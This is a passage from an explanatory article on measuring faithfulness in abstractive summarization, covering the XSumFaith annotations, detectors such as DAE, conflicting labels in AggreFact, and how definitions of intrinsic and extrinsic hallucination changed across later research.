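If the human verdicts were yes or no, the 2020 correlations convert roughly to ROC AUC, the measure used in *TRUE*. BERT-Large's correlation of 0.431 corresponds to a ROC AUC of about 80, and ROUGE-1's 0.197 to about 64. BERT-Large's converted score is close to T5-11B's 77.9, but the two studies used different rules for counting a summary as faithful, so BERT-Large was not necessarily as good as the much larger model.

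Pagnoni and colleagues checked this more directly by collecting new labels for summaries by the same four systems. They calculated correlations that control for differences between the systems, so that a metric can't score well just by separating better systems from worse ones. On XSum, two entailment metrics had the highest Spearman correlations (0.28 and 0.25), ROUGE-1 had 0.09, and two question-answering metrics had 0.07 and 0.01. But on Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, the entailment metrics fell to 0.04 and 0.07, below ROUGE-1's 0.15. Entailment has the best overall record on these summaries, but its lead depends on the classifier and the measure of agreement.

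### Training a detector on the labels

The annotations have been more useful for training detectors than the modest test scores might suggest. Goyal and Durrett used 2,000 of the summaries to train a detector called DAE (dependency arc entailment) and kept the other 500 for testing. DAE parses a summary into grammatical links between pairs of words, such as a verb and its subject, and predicts whether the article supports each link. It rejects the summary if it classifies any link as unsupported. For training, Goyal and Durrett labeled a link unsupported if either of its words was in a span that an annotator had marked.

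DAE, trained on labels that marked where the errors were, reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7. A model trained on the same summaries with only one label for each reached 65.6. The alternative at the time was to train on artificial errors, for example by swapping names or numbers in correct summaries. Detectors trained on tens of thousands of these scored between 50.9 and 54.2 on the same test, barely better than guessing, because XSum systems make different kinds of errors.

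DAE also located errors within summaries, although less reliably. It found 74.7% of the words annotators had marked, and 57.5% of the words it flagged were ones they had marked. What it learned did not transfer to other datasets. The best detector trained on the XSum labels scored 55.9 on CNN/DailyMail, compared with 76.7 for training on artificial errors.

### Conflicting labels and outdated systems

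*Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine sets of annotations into a benchmark called AggreFact. While removing duplicates, Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries that two datasets had labelled differently, and they relabelled all 100 themselves. For 98 of them, the two datasets were XSumFaith and FRANK, the collection by Pagnoni and colleagues.

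FRANK has 1,000 XSum summaries, all taken from the 2020 outputs, and about one in ten (98) have labels that conflict with XSumFaith's. These conflicts matter because consistent summaries are rare in both datasets. At each dataset's overall rate, XSumFaith would label about 102 of the 1,000 consistent and FRANK about 80. With 98 conflicts, the two would agree on only (102 + 80 − 98) / 2, or 42, consistent summaries. Kappa would be about 0.4, well below the agreement among the 2020 annotators. Half of any detector's balanced accuracy on XSumFaith depends on how it classifies this small, disputed group of consistent summaries.

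FRANK's 83% error rate for BERTS2S supports the general finding that most of that system's summaries were unfaithful, but two groups of annotators can agree on a rate while disagreeing about which summaries contain errors. The conflicting labels do not show which dataset is more often right. FRANK's annotators were crowd workers who had passed a test, and some of the conflicts may come from FRANK's broader definition of an error.

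*TRUE* includes a check for wrong labels, but it gives limited information about XSumFaith. The researchers inspected 100 random examples and judged 10 of the labels wrong. These came from eleven datasets with about 105,000 texts in total, of which MNBM contributes 2,500, so a uniform sample would contain only two or three of its summaries. Among 80 examples that all three of the best metrics had got wrong, 35 had wrong labels. Some apparent detector errors are therefore annotation errors, but the check doesn't show how many of them are in XSumFaith. A newer study, *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), has people settle disputed labels in two other datasets from the same collection.

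Tang and colleagues also criticized the age of the summarizers. They divided the summaries in AggreFact into those from pre-Transformer systems such as PTGEN, early Transformers such as BERTS2S, and newer pretrained systems such as BART. All of XSumFaith's machine summaries belong to the first two groups. The researchers concluded that much of the reported progress in error detection had come from catching the mistakes of outdated systems.

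Their figures support this for CNN/DailyMail, where balanced accuracy fell by about ten points on average between the oldest systems and the newest. The XSum figures show no such pattern. SummaC-Conv scored 67.5 on the oldest group and 67.0 on the newest, and QAFactEval, a question-answering metric, improved from 60.5 to 65.9. DAE, which was trained on the 2020 labels, was significantly better than every other metric on the newest XSum summaries, scoring 70.2 against 65.0 for the runner-up. The labels were evidently still useful for newer systems, as long as those systems were also trained on XSum.

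### Where measurement stands now

XSumFaith is still used as part of SummaC. *Rating Roulette* (2025), for example, uses SummaC to study whether language models used as judges give inconsistent judgments.

Entailment is still a standard way to measure faithfulness, now with better classifiers. *PrefixNLI* (2025) describes MiniCheck-7B, an entailment model, as the state of the art for this task. It checks each sentence of a summary against the whole source document, as the 2020 method did. The paper also uses GPT-4.1 to judge the summaries. Some of these scores are now close to their ceiling. In *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026), two systems score 100 on one automatic metric, so that metric cannot distinguish them.

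Detection remains unsolved despite high scores. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports that both trained detectors and language-model judges "continue to struggle" to identify hallucinations. It proposes FaithJudge, a language-model judge whose prompt includes examples of human-annotated summaries. Among the models listed on the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest hallucination rate, at 6.3%, and Qwen2.5-72B had the highest, at 20.7%. The rate was 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and about 16% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

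Newer models have since replaced all of these. Vectara, the company behind FaithJudge, has also introduced a harder leaderboard for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose articles it keeps private.

These rates are not directly comparable with the 73% for BERTS2S, because the articles, instructions and judges all differ. But detectors now face the opposite problem from the one in XSumFaith, where about nine in ten summaries are inconsistent and the difficulty is recognizing the few good ones. Most summaries from current models are good, so a useful detector has to find the occasional error without wrongly flagging the rest.

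## How the meaning of intrinsic and extrinsic changed

The SummaC benchmark merged intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations into one "inconsistent" label, but the two terms remained in use and spread to research on large language models. Their meaning changed as they spread. Maynez and colleagues sorted errors "by the information source", meaning whether the material in a span came from the article. Many later papers cite them but sort errors by a different criterion, usually without noting the change.

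### From origin to contradiction

The meanings began to change within a year of the 2020 paper. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) called an error intrinsic if it contradicts the document and extrinsic if the document neither supports nor contradicts it, and they presented these as the 2020 types. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) did the same in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which became a standard reference. They wrote that they were following earlier work, including the 2020 paper, but defined intrinsic hallucination as output that "contradicts the source content" and extrinsic hallucination as output that "can neither be supported nor contradicted by the source".

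The two definitions often agree, because a jumbled fact usually contradicts the article and an invented one usually has no counterpart in it. They disagree when a summary uses the article's own words to assert something the article leaves open, which is intrinsic under the 2020 rule but extrinsic under the survey's definition. They also disagree when a summary contradicts the article with a word that isn't in it, as in the survey's first example of an intrinsic hallucination. The source text gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. Since "2021" appears nowhere in the source, the error would be extrinsic under the 2020 rule.

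The 2020 results also suggest that a hallucination's origin is separate from whether it contradicts the article. The entailment classifier labeled 33.0% of TCONVS2S's summaries as contradicting their articles, the highest share of the four systems. TCONVS2S also had the highest extrinsic rate, but only the third-highest intrinsic rate. The classifier was rough, so this is weak evidence, but the study's intrinsic rates are clearly not counts of contradictions.

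Judging whether a summary contradicts its source can be as hard as judging where its content came from. In an example from Huang and colleagues, an article reports an earthquake north of the city of Lucca. They count the summary's "central Italy" as a contradiction, although Lucca is in Tuscany, which Italy's statistics office classes as central.

Some summarization researchers kept the older meaning. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) defines intrinsic errors as misread source information. It reports intrinsic errors in 22.0% of its XSum examples, extrinsic errors in 58.8%, and both in 9.63%. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) also classifies errors by origin, then divides extrinsic errors into accurate, once accurate but outdated, and unverifiable. Figures from these studies can be compared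 with the 2020 figures, unlike those based on the survey's definitions.

### From the article to the training data

A chatbot answering a question often has no article to be faithful to, so researchers had to decide what else could serve as the source. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes extrinsic hallucinations as output that cannot be verified against either the provided context or external knowledge bases. It then introduces its own categories, which separate factual errors from failures to follow the user's input.

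Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object that this survey and another from 2023 conflate hallucination with factuality. (Three of them had also worked on the 2022 survey.) Judging factuality requires an authority outside the model, and it can be hard to agree on one. They argue that hallucination should depend only on what the model has had access to. They define an extrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the training data, and an intrinsic hallucination as one that is inconsistent with the input.

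Their examples concern the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the most recent host. This answer became false after the 2024 Games in Paris, but it is not a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Another model is given a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars. Asked where the document says the Games were held, it answers "Paris". This answer is factually true, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the document.

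The distinction matters for fixing errors. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without having any more information, while a model with access to newer documents can correct outdated facts. But the definition is hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in because they assume that most advanced models trained on it. They also ask models about things that do not exist. Checking answers against Wikipedia looks much like a test of factuality, limited to facts that were probably in the model's training data.

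Other papers do not use this meaning consistently. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) cites the 2020 paper but describes extrinsic hallucinations as contradicting "the training data or external reality", which combines two criteria that *HalluLens* separates. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), another survey, still compares output with a source document. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adopts the training-data definition but illustrates it with a summary that mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine when the article does not. Those trials took place, and the training data of a 2025 model would include reports of them, so the example fits only the older, source-based meaning.

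### Three spans under three definitions

How the London mayor summaries are labeled depends heavily on the definition used. Maynez and colleagues assigned the labels in the 2020 column, and those in the other columns follow the later definitions as written. An asterisk marks a disputable entry.

| Span | Origin (2020) | Contradiction (2022) | Training data and input (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Former London mayor", for Sadiq Khan | intrinsic | extrinsic* | intrinsic* |
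| "Nigel", for Zac Goldsmith | extrinsic | intrinsic | intrinsic |
| "2016", for the election | extrinsic* | extrinsic* | not a hallucination* |

The words "former London mayor" come from the article, so the span is intrinsic by origin. It is extrinsic under the 2022 definition, because the article neither confirms nor rules out that Khan had ever been mayor. A reader could object that the article implicitly contradicts the claim, since no journalist would introduce a former mayor simply as "Labour's Sadiq Khan". The span is intrinsic under the *HalluLens* definition, which includes content the input does not support. It arguably meets the *HalluLens* definition of extrinsic too, since the article does not refute it and it conflicts with the training data, because Khan first became mayor in 2016 and still held the office in 2017, when XSum's articles end.

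The name "Nigel" is not in the article, so it is extrinsic by origin. It also contradicts the name the article gives, so it is intrinsic under both later definitions. Similarly, Ji and colleagues' example of an intrinsic error in translation changes "Michael went to the bookstore" to "Jerry didn't go to the bookstore".

The year "2016" is extrinsic under both the 2020 and 2022 definitions, because the article neither mentions nor contradicts it. Both labels are disputable, since a reader who knows when the article appeared could infer the year. Under *HalluLens* the year is not extrinsic, because the training data includes BBC articles published after the election. It is also consistent with the article, so under the part of the *HalluLens* definition of intrinsic that requires inconsistency, it is not a hallucination at all. But that definition also includes content "not supported by the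 original input query", and under that part "2016" would be intrinsic.

The journalist's own sentence contains the same "2016", but the 2025 definition of extrinsic does not apply to it because a journalist has no training data. The 2020 study's comparison between journalists and machines, one of its most informative parts, therefore cannot be restated using that definition.

### Objections to the split

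Even with a fixed definition, one span can contain both types of hallucination. In "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", the party and the surname come from the article, but the first name does not. An annotator who marks the whole phrase has to pick one label. The published rates imply that at least 8% of each system's summaries had both an intrinsic and an extrinsic hallucination.

The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic errors also varies between datasets. Tang and colleagues converted the labels of four datasets in AggreFact into a shared scheme, which classified each error as intrinsic or extrinsic and by whether it lay in a noun phrase, a predicate or the whole sentence. They inspected 30 inconsistent summaries from each of three datasets and found that their conversion was more than 90% accurate. In several cases, however, they thought the original annotators had labelled an extrinsic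 error as intrinsic, or the reverse.

They also found that the mix of error types for the same summarizer varied between datasets. On XSum, BART had more intrinsic errors in Goyal and Durrett's labels, but more extrinsic errors in noun phrases in CLIFF, a dataset labelled by two experts. XSumFaith and FRANK differed dramatically even though they cover the same systems' summaries. Some of that difference comes from the conversion, because FRANK's "entity error" can be of either type and FRANK has no category for a wholly wrong sentence. The BART comparison is better evidence because both datasets originally used the terms intrinsic and extrinsic. But the samples were small, and CLIFF's annotators agreed only modestly on XSum (a kappa of 0.35).

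Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, criticizes Ji and colleagues' 2022 definitions on logical grounds. Suppose a system has to describe a restaurant that serves Italian food at low prices. "An affordable veggie Italian restaurant" includes all of this information but adds that the restaurant is vegetarian. "A veggie restaurant" makes the same addition and also omits the cuisine and the prices. Both descriptions count as extrinsic hallucinations under the definitions, although the errors differ and could mislead customers in different ways. "An Italian restaurant" only omits the prices, and the definitions have no category for that.

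Van Deemter's alternative asks whether the output follows from the input and whether the input follows from the output:

| Output follows from input | Input follows from output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | well matched |
| yes | no | too weak |
| no | yes | too strong |
| no | no | independent or contradictory |

This works best when the output should express everything in the input. A summary is supposed to leave things out, so the second column mostly doesn't matter. Without that column, a claim either follows from the article, contradicts it or does neither, and these are the survey's own categories. If the article is consistent and the output makes a single clear claim, exactly one category applies. The objection is therefore much stronger for restaurant descriptions than for news summaries.

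Contradictory input becomes a serious problem again for chatbots. Van Deemter notes that if all the data behind a model's response counts as its input, that input will tend to contradict itself. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so no output could be a hallucination. *HalluLens* avoids this problem by accepting any statement that some part of the training data supports, but it therefore also accepts falsehoods the model learned from that data.

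Some misleading text fits neither type. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, quotes a basketball report: "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 pts". Thomas scored 15, but for the other team. Neither sentence contradicts the game's statistics or goes beyond them, but most readers will wrongly conclude that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would call this a hallucination. The 2020 definition might cover it, as a misuse of material from the source, but the 2022 definition would not.

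### Reasons to keep two types

People usually defend the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination by arguing that the two types have different causes and need different checks. Maynez and colleagues suggested a different cause for each type but tested neither explanation.

Tang and colleagues measured how often detectors caught faulty summaries that contained only one type of error. On XSum, the question-answering metric QAFactEval caught 66.8% of summaries with intrinsic noun-phrase errors and 55.1% of those with extrinsic ones. SummaC-Conv, which uses entailment, caught 54.1% and 64.5%, respectively. On CNN/DailyMail, however, both were better at extrinsic errors, so the type of error a detector catches more often can depend on the dataset.

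Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, found a sharper contrast in six open language models. They used the training-data definition, which they credited to the 2022 survey, although it comes from *HalluLens*. One of their detectors, semantic entropy, samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings vary. It worked best for extrinsic hallucinations, because a model that lacks a fact tends to invent a different answer each time. It did poorly on intrinsic ones, where the models tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Detectors based on attention, the weights a model gives to earlier words, did better on intrinsic hallucinations. When one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, was given passages that contradicted themselves, semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 47, no better than guessing, and the best attention method had 72.

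Hajji and colleagues' result is good evidence that errors of memory and errors of reading need different detectors. It does not support the 2020 distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination, because they count a made-up answer that isn't in the passage as intrinsic, while it would be extrinsic under the 2022 survey's definition. They also took their intrinsic examples from questions with a passage and their extrinsic examples from questions without one, so the difference in task may explain part of the contrast.

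In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) try to test for causes more directly. They ask a model the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model had access to the knowledge, and they call the original error a semantic illusion. If none does, and the model never expresses uncertainty, they call it a confabulation. Existing remedies worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The labels depend on the model and the wordings tried, since one more wording could always produce the right answer and change a confabulation to a semantic illusion. The method also needs questions with known answers, so it could not simply replace the labels on XSum's summaries.

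### Stating the reference world

A proposal from December 2025, since revised as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026), aims to cover all these uses with one definition. An evaluator specifies a reference world, which could be an article, a database or the real world, along with which part of it the model can access and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

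Applied to the London mayor summaries, the definition gives different verdicts for different worlds:

| Reference world | "Former London mayor" | "Nigel" | "2016" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The article, with omitted facts unknown | unknown | false | unknown |
| The article, with omitted facts false | false | false | false |
| The real world in 2015 | false | false | true |

Only the second row matches the 2020 judgment that all three are hallucinations. It is not entirely clear from the proposal which of the first two rows applies to summaries. Its summarization example treats the article as "a complete and authoritative description", which suggests that claims missing from the article are false. But Liu and colleagues also write that if evaluators cannot evaluate a claim, they should mark it as unknown instead of automatically treating it as a hallucination.

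The proposal would make disagreements easier to see, and a paper that followed it could not switch sources without saying so. It does not determine which reference world to use when judging a summary, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between conflicting sources can be subjective. It also cannot recover the 2020 types. When the article is the reference world, the 2022 split corresponds roughly to false and unknown claims, but labeling a claim "false" does not record whether its words came from the article.
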